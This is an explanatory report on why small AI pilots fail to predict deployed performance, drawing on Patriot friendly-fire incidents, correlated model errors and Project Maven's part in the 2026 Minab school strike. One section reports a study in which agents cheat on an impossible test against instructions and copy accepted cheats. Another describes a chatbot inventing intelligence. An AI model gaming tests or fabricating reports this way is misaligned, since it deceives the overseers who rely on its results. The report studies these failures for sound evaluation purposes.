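Officials can reweight a pilot's results for a different mix of the conditions it sampled, but they cannot use those results to estimate accuracy in conditions it left out. Suppose the unit that expected a 3.8% error rate finds that a tenth of its cases will involve snow, which the pilot never included. If the remaining cases keep the same mix, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.4%, if the recognizer is perfect in snow, to 13.4%, if it is always wrong there. Only evidence from outside the pilot, such as experience with similar systems, could narrow that range.

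### Retraining in the field

Australia, Britain and the United States have tried to reduce the gap by retraining models where they use them. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), their AUKUS security partnership held a trial at Upavon airfield in England in April 2023, where teams exchanged models between the countries' aircraft and retrained models while the drones carrying them were in flight. Forces News (2023) reports that the retraining was meant to improve recognition of known targets and add new ones. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a later trial, during a US-hosted exercise, in which an AI team again retrained models and loaded them onto drones.

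In June 2026, soldiers from the three AUKUS countries flew up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain, in almost continuous rain. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says repeated rounds of identification and confirmation made the models better at spotting targets in difficult woodland. This is the right kind of remedy for an unfamiliar landscape, but none of the AUKUS announcements gives an accuracy figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models improved.

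Testers also cannot tell how well the improvement would hold up in other places. A model that improves over three weeks in the same woods may have become better at recognizing the targets, or may only have learned features of those woods. Shaya's networks scored 96.8% on new images from familiar scenes but failed in new scenes, so testers would need to keep one wood out of the retraining and measure accuracy there. They should also rerun the earlier cases, since retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well.

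These checks are more important when countries exchange models. A model that British soldiers have adapted to wet English woodland would be in unfamiliar conditions again if an Australian unit used it in Australia.

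## Failures that appear when many systems operate together

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its software can identify a target and fire with little human involvement. A trial of one battery could not have reproduced all the causes of these deaths, because part of the danger came from the number of radars and aircraft operating in the same area. AI systems can also fail in ways that a pilot program at one site cannot reveal. Thousands of offices may rely on one model and so share its errors, and AI agents may copy one another's mistakes.

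### Millions of encounters over Iraq

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. The United States deployed up to 40 fire units, and four allies deployed another 22. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The crews stopped eight of the missiles and probably the ninth, so the board judged the missile defense a substantial success.

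The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so "even very-low-probability failures" could lead to a shootdown. Multiplying 41,000 flights by the board's round figure of 60 units gives 2.46 million pairings of a flight with a unit. Two shootdowns in that many pairings is about 0.8 per million. This rate is crude because many flights never came within range of a given unit and others passed it repeatedly.

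At that rate, a trial in which one battery tracked 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 0.08% chance of producing a shootdown. For a 95% chance of seeing one, testers would have needed about 3.7 million pairings of a battery with a friendly flight, more than occurred in the war. Doubling both the batteries and the aircraft quadruples the number of pairings.

Real targets were so scarce that even this tiny error rate greatly increased the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, counts 11 engagements in *Patriot Wars* (2017), two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft.

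### Which causes depended on scale

The number of encounters explains why a rare error was likely to happen somewhere, but not why it was possible. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes failures that mostly needed only one battery and one aircraft. The software had very broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the Tornado's descent toward its base met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew, so it did not answer the battery's coded query. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

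The F/A-18 shootdown involved more interaction. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Then a radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. As Hawley recounts, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the jet.

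Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a source for such false targets in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If a pulse from a second, similar radar hits the same aircraft, the first radar may mistake that echo for its own. An echo that arrives 0.1 milliseconds late appears to have traveled an extra 30 kilometers out and back, so the radar displays a "ghost" about 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. At certain altitudes and distances, the ghost appears to fall like a ballistic missile. Hawley's account supports interference as the cause but does not confirm this mechanism.

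A battery operating alone has no neighbor to interfere with it, but 60 batteries form 1,770 pairs, and only those close together can interfere with each other. John Pike, a defense analyst, told MIT Technology Review (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

| Cause | Aircraft | What a trial would have needed to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Tornado | One battery and an aircraft descending toward it |
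| Faulty identification equipment | Tornado | One battery and one aircraft with the fault |
| Missing communications equipment | Tornado | One battery with the equipment it would really have |
| Training to trust the software | Both | One crew and realistic false alarms |
| Misunderstood order | F/A-18 | A headquarters and at least one battery |
| Radar interference | F/A-18 | At least two radars at the wrong distance |
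| Number of encounters | Both | Millions of pairings |

Before the war, the Army had tested the newest version of Patriot with only one flight simulator. That limited the operational test to one battery at a time, according to the Pentagon testing office's review for fiscal year 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The office called for one or two more simulators so that testers could study a whole battalion, and for tests during large coalition exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors.

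### One model in 1,000 offices

When many systems run the same AI model, one flaw can cause many simultaneous errors. An opinion article in Small Wars Journal (2025) makes this point by contrasting the 2003 failure of one Patriot battery's identification system with a future failure repeated at every node that runs the same model. This overstates the difference, because Patriot's broad criteria were generic and other batteries probably used them too.

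Suppose 1,000 benefits offices use AI to check applications, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error on any working day. That averages ten serious errors a day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. The average is the same whether the errors are independent or have a common source, such as a faulty update that reaches every office overnight. But a common source could cause errors in all 1,000 offices on the same day, while independent errors would rarely affect more than 20.

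| Source of errors | Average offices in error per day | Typical worst day of the year | Chance that all 1,000 err together at least once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 20 offices | Practically zero |
| Half shared, half independent | 10 | 1,000 offices | 71% |
| Entirely shared | 10 | 1,000 offices | 92% |

An appeals staff that can handle 30 cases a day could keep up on almost any day in the first row but would be overwhelmed on the worst day in the other rows. If every office failed at once, none could cover for another. But people would probably notice 1,000 simultaneous failures within hours, and one repair might fix them all, while ten scattered errors could go unnoticed for months.

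A pilot in one office cannot distinguish these cases, because in each of them the office has a 55% chance of going 60 working days without an error. Adding offices helps less than it seems, for the same reason that repeated tasks by one user add little information. If errors are independent, ten offices have only a 0.2% chance of all going 60 days without an error, so a clean record would be good evidence of a lower error rate. If errors are entirely shared, the chance is still 55%, and the other nine offices add no information.

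Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a model used across institutions makes their errors perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation would require the offices to send the model equivalent cases, and a rural office may never receive the kind of application the model gets wrong. The correlation can still be high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model on the same questions. By the design-effect formula, ten such agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

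Buying models from several vendors reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If an agency replaces one highly accurate model with three from different vendors, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

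Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, every firm would have rejected only about 0.3% of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20. If all the firms had used one model, they would all have rejected the same 75%. A trial at one firm would have shown a 75% rejection rate in every case, without showing how many of those applicants all the other firms had also rejected.

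*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence or a different set of models and questions. For example, two models may share an error because the question is hard for everyone, not because the models are alike. The cause matters when deciding whether a change of vendor would help, but it matters less when planning how many appeals staff to hire, because the errors arrive on the same day either way.

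### Agents that copy one another

In the office example, all copies of a model share the same fault, but they do not influence one another. AI agents that read each other's work can pass on errors, so one agent's failure rate r(x) depends on what the others have just done.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with preregistered designs and predictions. They involved 20,111 agents, though some experiments counted the same agent again in each round. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks, such as code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it as faulty.

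When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats in the record to test this effect. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Luna's high starting rate of 44% came largely from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

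Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No work carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because neighbors may cheat on the same problem without copying each other. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

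Much of the setting was artificial. Every problem was a programming task with an impossible test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. About 80% of the agents ran on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 94% figure is therefore not a forecast for a government office, but the gap between 7% and 94% shows how poorly a test of one agent can predict its behavior in a group.

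Size alone did not cause the cheating. When the record was empty, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. Larger groups are more dangerous when more agents read each error. Suppose an agent that reads a wrong answer has a 10% chance of copying it. If five agents read each answer, one error leads to 0.5 more on average, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two errors including the first. With nine readers, the total is ten. With 12, each error produces 1.2 new ones on average, and the mistake can keep spreading until no agents are left to copy it. A pilot with six agents has at most five readers per answer, so it could never show this kind of spread.

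*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) develops a related theory, in which agents that improve one another's abilities can reach a dangerous "takeoff" once their number crosses a threshold. The theory does not establish whether any existing population is near that threshold. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that groups of agents pose distinct risks. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reviews three recent security incidents and concludes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members, though it is not yet clear how strongly the agents influenced one another. Similar failures could arise among the more than 100,000 agents that defense staff have built on GenAI.mil if those agents began to use each other's output.

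### What larger tests can reveal

Simulation works best for software agents because testers can copy them easily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration an organization will use and letting them interact over many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. A simulation doesn't always have to be as large as the planned deployment. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The relationship between the group's opinion and each agent's choice kept the same shape at every size, and the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

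Other behavior is harder to extrapolate. In a simple coordination game, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that outcomes changed non-linearly with group size, and that the pattern differed between models. An agency should therefore test several group sizes and check whether the pattern changes before relying on a forecast. Simulations of physical systems are also limited, because a simulator produces effects such as radar interference only if its designers thought to include them.

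Large exercises use real equipment, so they can expose interactions that nobody modeled. For example, two radars that interfere at a certain distance may do so repeatedly, so an exercise can reveal the problem in an afternoon. Exercises are still poor at measuring rare events. An exercise with ten batteries and 500 flights has 5,000 battery-flight pairings, which at the 2003 rate gives a 0.4% chance of a mistaken shootdown.

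Someone also has to act on what a test finds. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem permanently. Hawley reports that tests of later software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script.

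Exercises can also be too short. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's strike group among the causes. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. An official in the group had wanted more than two days of joint sailing, so that crews could find out what didn't work and try alternatives. The identification system and the data link between ships and aircraft had also been failing for weeks, so scale was again only part of the cause. Friendly fire remains a danger. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es, according to Toropin's *U.S. military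 explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

Pilots at several sites are the most practical way to look for shared errors in office software, provided that every site runs the same version at the same time and records the date of each failure. If ten offices each had a 1% chance of an error per day and their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of 60-day pilots would include a day on which three or more offices failed. One such day therefore strongly suggests a common cause, but a pilot without one offers little reassurance, because 55% of pilots would have no failures even if every error struck all ten offices at once. Officials could learn more by loading a deliberately outdated benefits rule into a test copy of the system at all ten offices, then recording how many offices notice and how long they take to warn the others.

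## Project Maven from first trials to the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to see whether image-recognition software could help analysts search drone video. In 2026, US forces used software of the same name to identify and rank targets throughout Iran. On the first day of the war, they also hit an elementary school that a military database still listed as part of a neighboring base. Maven's history lets readers compare what officials measured beforehand with what later went wrong.

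### Contracts without requirements

Google was an early partner in the project but pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing it. Democracy Now! reports that Palantir then took over and has run Maven ever since. This account is simplified, because the name now covers two things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a Maven program that analyzes imagery for potential targets, which people then assess, and the agency has hired several AI vendors. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a larger platform that combines imagery with many other kinds of intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

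Agency officials told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The vendors worked in short cycles and were supposed to deliver something every week, but without written requirements, the agency could not hold them to account for those deliveries.

Starting without firm targets was defensible, because officials in 2017 knew little about what such software could do with military video, and any required accuracy would have been partly a guess. But a vendor cannot fail a trial that has no standard, and the agency also loses a baseline for judging later models. If nobody recorded how often the first models mistook a farm vehicle for a military one, the agency cannot tell how much the later ones improved.

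Maven's managers did learn from this. They added more detailed AI requirements to each round of follow-on contracts, including metrics for model performance. They also gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before committing to larger purchases. Their teams came to include testing officials and cybersecurity experts as well as engineers. GAO presents Maven as an example for other agencies, and its purchasing practices are worth following.

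These improvements concern what vendors deliver, and they help only with dangers that someone thought to write into the contract. A metric for image recognition can show that a model finds trucks reliably, but it does not cover the age of the intelligence records that planners combine with the images. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek in November 2026 that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

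### People against software

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are scarce and poor. One comparison gives an accuracy of about 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts. The Slop, a news site of doubtful reliability, repeats these numbers and credits them to Forbes, but does not specify the objects, the kind of imagery or the version of the software. The figures probably describe an older version, so they do not show how well Maven recognized objects in 2026.

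Even a well-documented comparison of this kind would answer only part of the question, because Maven is meant to work alongside people, and the two percentages don't show how often the software and the analysts miss the same targets. If the percentages are shares of real targets found, then out of 100 targets the software misses 40 and the analysts miss 16. If their misses are independent, about six targets escape both, and the team finds 94%. If the software also misses everything the analysts miss, the team finds 84%, no better than the analysts alone.

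These figures also leave out false alarms, which matter more for civilians. An overall average doesn't show the effects of weather and viewing angle. The Air Force's experimental recognizer was right about a quarter of the time after its sensor changed, so a commander in Iran would have needed results for Iranian terrain and the sensors used there.

### From 85 targets to 13,000

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American military operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual US strikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as members of its security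 forces.

The campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was far larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's pace works out at one target every 86 seconds.

A rare mistake that a small operation would probably avoid becomes likely in a large one. If, for illustration, one listed target in 1,000 were really a civilian building with an outdated label, an operation against 85 targets would have an 8% chance of including one. A day with 1,000 targets would have a 63% chance, and a campaign of 13,000 would include 13 on average. Even if every strike on the 85 targets in February 2024 had been correct, the rule of three would have shown only that the error rate was below about 3.5%, with 95% confidence. That rate would allow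 for up to about 460 mistakes among 13,000 targets.

By the time of the war, Maven was no longer a trial in practice. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, values Maven's contract at $1.3 billion, and the Defense Department had reportedly made the platform central to its operations over the previous year.

### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

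Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the most specific official description of Maven's work at a Palantir conference two weeks into the war. He said the system merged information from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by Stanley's account, Maven also identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a given target and proposed how to attack it, including the direction of approach and the weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes.

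The time savings probably had military value. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns about a missile launcher sooner is more likely to survive. Speed is easier to defend in warning pilots than in choosing buildings to bomb, because a false warning usually only makes a pilot take a detour.

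Accounts of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are less consistent. The Washington Institute describes it as an additional layer of reasoning inside Maven. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in choosing targets, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes an early description of Claude's role.

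Some of this disagreement may be over what "target identification" means. A model that summarizes reports on a site already on the planners' list contributes to target identification without choosing the site. No public log appears to exist of what staff asked Claude or what it answered, so the stronger claim that it proposed the first day's targets remains unconfirmed. If it mainly summarized intelligence, even accurate summaries would have repeated errors from outdated records.

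Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. According to Olson, the model was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. Officials often defend a rollout by saying they can stop it if something goes wrong. A small pilot is an easy test of that promise because few other systems depend on the tool yet.

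### The Minab school strike

On the morning of February 28, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while classes were in session. Early reports of the death toll varied widely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, and heise online reported over 160. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, gives a slightly higher number of children, at least 123.

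President Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied data that still showed the two as one site. The newspaper analyzed satellite images and found that a fence had separated them since sometime between 2013 and 2016.

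Later reporting showed that the military had several chances to notice the change:

- Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, Torpey reports. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.
- In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.
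- Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.
- Before the war, analysts were unable to update all the target information in time, according to CNN's reporting in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and playground were already visible, so the age of the images alone would not explain the mistake. Either the images were too poor to show these details or nobody examined them for signs that the building's use had changed.

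The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Even before Project Maven began, in the mid-2010s, target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Repeating the reviews gave less protection than it might seem, because reviewers who consult the same database entry tend to repeat its mistake. Semafor makes a similar point about Minab, where reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

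US targeting doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

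### How much AI contributed

In March, officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. Semafor's sources also blamed people. By September, however, officials involved in the unreleased inquiry had told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, Torpey reports. Staff had entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidates, and Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day.

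The two accounts can be reconciled because they address different questions. In March the question was mainly whether software had misidentified the building, and no public evidence suggests that it had. The later finding is that some users believed Maven would flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is not clear why they believed this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

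Each side could therefore have done its job as it understood it and still left the record unchecked. Testing the software against its specification would not find this kind of failure, because the specification apparently did not include the check. Testers would have had to ask users what they thought the software checked and compare their answers with what it actually checked.

After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This account of a company's response to criticism is anonymous and includes no numbers. If it is accurate, an automatic check could be built within months, and the main obstacle before the war was that nobody had required one.

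A check against public maps might have caught the Minab error too, since they showed the school. But it would miss unlisted schools, and an enemy could try to exploit it by labeling a barracks as a clinic. It could send doubtful cases to an analyst but could not replace one.

Software can also introduce errors. Torpey describes a case in which a special operations analyst's chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An agency can look for such inventions by comparing a model's answers with its sources. That check would not have caught the error at Minab, because the source itself was wrong.

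### Speed and human checking

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that a target is military. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault had reduced the time for extra confirmations. In O'Connor's article, other former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

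This argument is more convincing for the later weeks of the campaign than for its first morning. Analysts have to judge a mobile missile launcher quickly because it may move within minutes. The Minab building had stood in the same place for years and the military had long listed it as a target, so there was time to check it before the war. But someone had to be assigned to check it, and the number of people available for such work had fallen sharply.

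Torpey reports that the department's staff for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% over several years to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own group had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Software can lengthen a target list in minutes, but it does not add staff to check the targets. If a basic check took 30 minutes per target, one person would need more than 12 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need little more than one. This example is simplified, because the specialists also advise on policy and did not necessarily review every target.

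Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or days into seconds. An agency could use the saved time to process more targets or to check the same number more thoroughly. The available accounts suggest that much of the time saved in Iran was used on more targets. A trial that reports only time saved cannot predict this choice, because commanders make it later and under pressure.

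Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs. If he is right, the military was building Maven to speed up targeting while it was losing the people who could catch targeting mistakes.

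### The unreleased inquiry

Central Command assigned the investigation to a general from outside the command. According to CNN's account in Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command had held it since. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the usual in-depth intelligence review was also delayed, while Crust News says nobody ever ordered it.

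In October, Bloomberg reported that aides to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3. The report had been nearly finished for months and reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, according to O'Connor. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what role AI had played in identifying the school, and the department has not publicly answered.

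Nearly everything known about Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous officials, several of whom work for organizations with a reason to shift blame. Central Command can blame the DIA's database, the DIA can blame the command's decision not to check, and both can blame Palantir. Reporting by several news organizations and, in part, satellite images support the claims that the record was old and that nobody acted on the analyst's note. The claim of overreliance on Maven is plausible but rests on fewer sources, who have not said how many users misunderstood the system.

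In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged the failure to verify the target to be worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. These legal judgments concern verification and would apply in much the same way if planners had drawn up the target list by hand.

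### Which links any trial had measured

A strike like this depends on a chain of steps. For each step, the table compares what reporters and officials have described at Minab with the publicly known results.

| Link | Reported at Minab | Public evidence from before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in images | No reported error | About 60% for software and 84% for people, test conditions unknown |
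| Keeping target records current | A school still listed as part of a base | Known deficiencies, but no apparent error rate |
| Human review | Several reviews missed the change; vetting uncertain | No apparent measurement of errors caught |
| Tempo | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Claims of time saved, with no matching count of errors |

Image recognition is the only link in the chain with a published score, and it has no reported failure. Even perfect image recognition would have been of little use if the database wrongly listed a correctly located building as a naval facility. The department may have tested the other links in secret. If it did, the results either did not reveal the weakness or did not lead anyone to correct it in time.

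A trial could have measured the middle two links without firing a weapon. Organizers could collect 200 sites that had changed from military to civilian use, restore their old database entries in a test copy, and mix them into a practice list of several thousand. The share of these sites that reached the final list would estimate how often the whole process passes on an outdated record. Running the exercise at 50 targets a day and again at 1,000 would show how much the checking weakens with speed. Organizers could have planned this without foreseeing the next war, because analysts had already met the problem in Syria.

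Minab shows that this failure can happen in a system that includes Maven, but not that Maven made such failures more common. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI involved, killing 290 people, and investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. A fair comparison would need the number of civilian sites struck by mistake per 1,000 targets, with and without Maven, in campaigns against similar targets. No such figures appear to exist.

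The error rate per target would also leave out how many targets were struck. If Maven halved the chance of a mistake on each target but let commanders strike three times as many, the number of mistakes would rise by 50%. Each strike would be safer, but more civilians would die in total. Which measure matters depends on whether commanders would have struck the additional targets anyway, over a longer war.

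One known error among the first day's 1,000 targets does not give an error rate either. The error at Minab became known because so many children died and because the fragments and video were public. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be discovered. The Arms Control Association notes that news organizations reported damage to other civilian facilities in Iran, while the White House maintained that every target was legitimate.

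Lewis told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. The Pentagon has had reason to be wary of such checks. Egypt Independent reported that Hegseth and the White House were upset with the DIA's leaders after an agency assessment of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites undermined the president's claims about their success, and that the agency's director later lost the job. A small assessment of Maven would be enough, but it would need some protection from that pressure. Independent analysts could draw 600 of the 13,000 targets at random and establish what each site was on the day of the strike. If they found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 0.5%, which would still allow for up to 65 wrongly chosen sites across the campaign.

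## Operational testing, staged rollout and monitoring after fielding

Operational testing is meant to find mistakes before troops receive a system, whereas a review of Maven's past targets would reveal them only after the missiles had landed. Staged rollout limits how many people a remaining fault can harm, and monitoring shows whether the system still works as it did in the tests.

### What operational testing adds to a pilot

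The Defense Department distinguishes developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers check a design and report the results to its builders. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that in operational testing, the government evaluates whether a system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions, before full production or deployment. A system can pass developmental testing but fail operational testing. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that an AI system's technical scores may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

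Independent testers do not answer to the office buying the system, so they have less reason to want a good result. In a pilot, by contrast, the manager who chose the tool often decides what counts as a failure. Still, independent testers are not fully separate from the programs they test. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on those programs for money to invest in digital tools.

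Testing a system with typical users, rather than a pilot program's volunteers, helps reveal whether people trust it too much or too little. The Federation of American Scientists describes a military research program in which AI flew aircraft in simulated air combat. Expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Before the Minab strike, by contrast, some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much. Testing the software alone would not have revealed either problem.

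Testers also plan which conditions to include. The earlier example of terrain, weather, viewing angle and jamming had 72 combinations, too many to test well. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, suggests *combinatorial testing*. In a common version, testers include every pair of conditions, such as fog with jamming, at least once, which takes only 12 well-chosen combinations. A test of 5,000 tasks would then have about 417 tasks per combination. If none of those 417 failed, that would put the combination's failure rate below about 0.7%, compared with 4.3% if testers spread the tasks over all 72. But the test could miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as fog, woodland and jamming.

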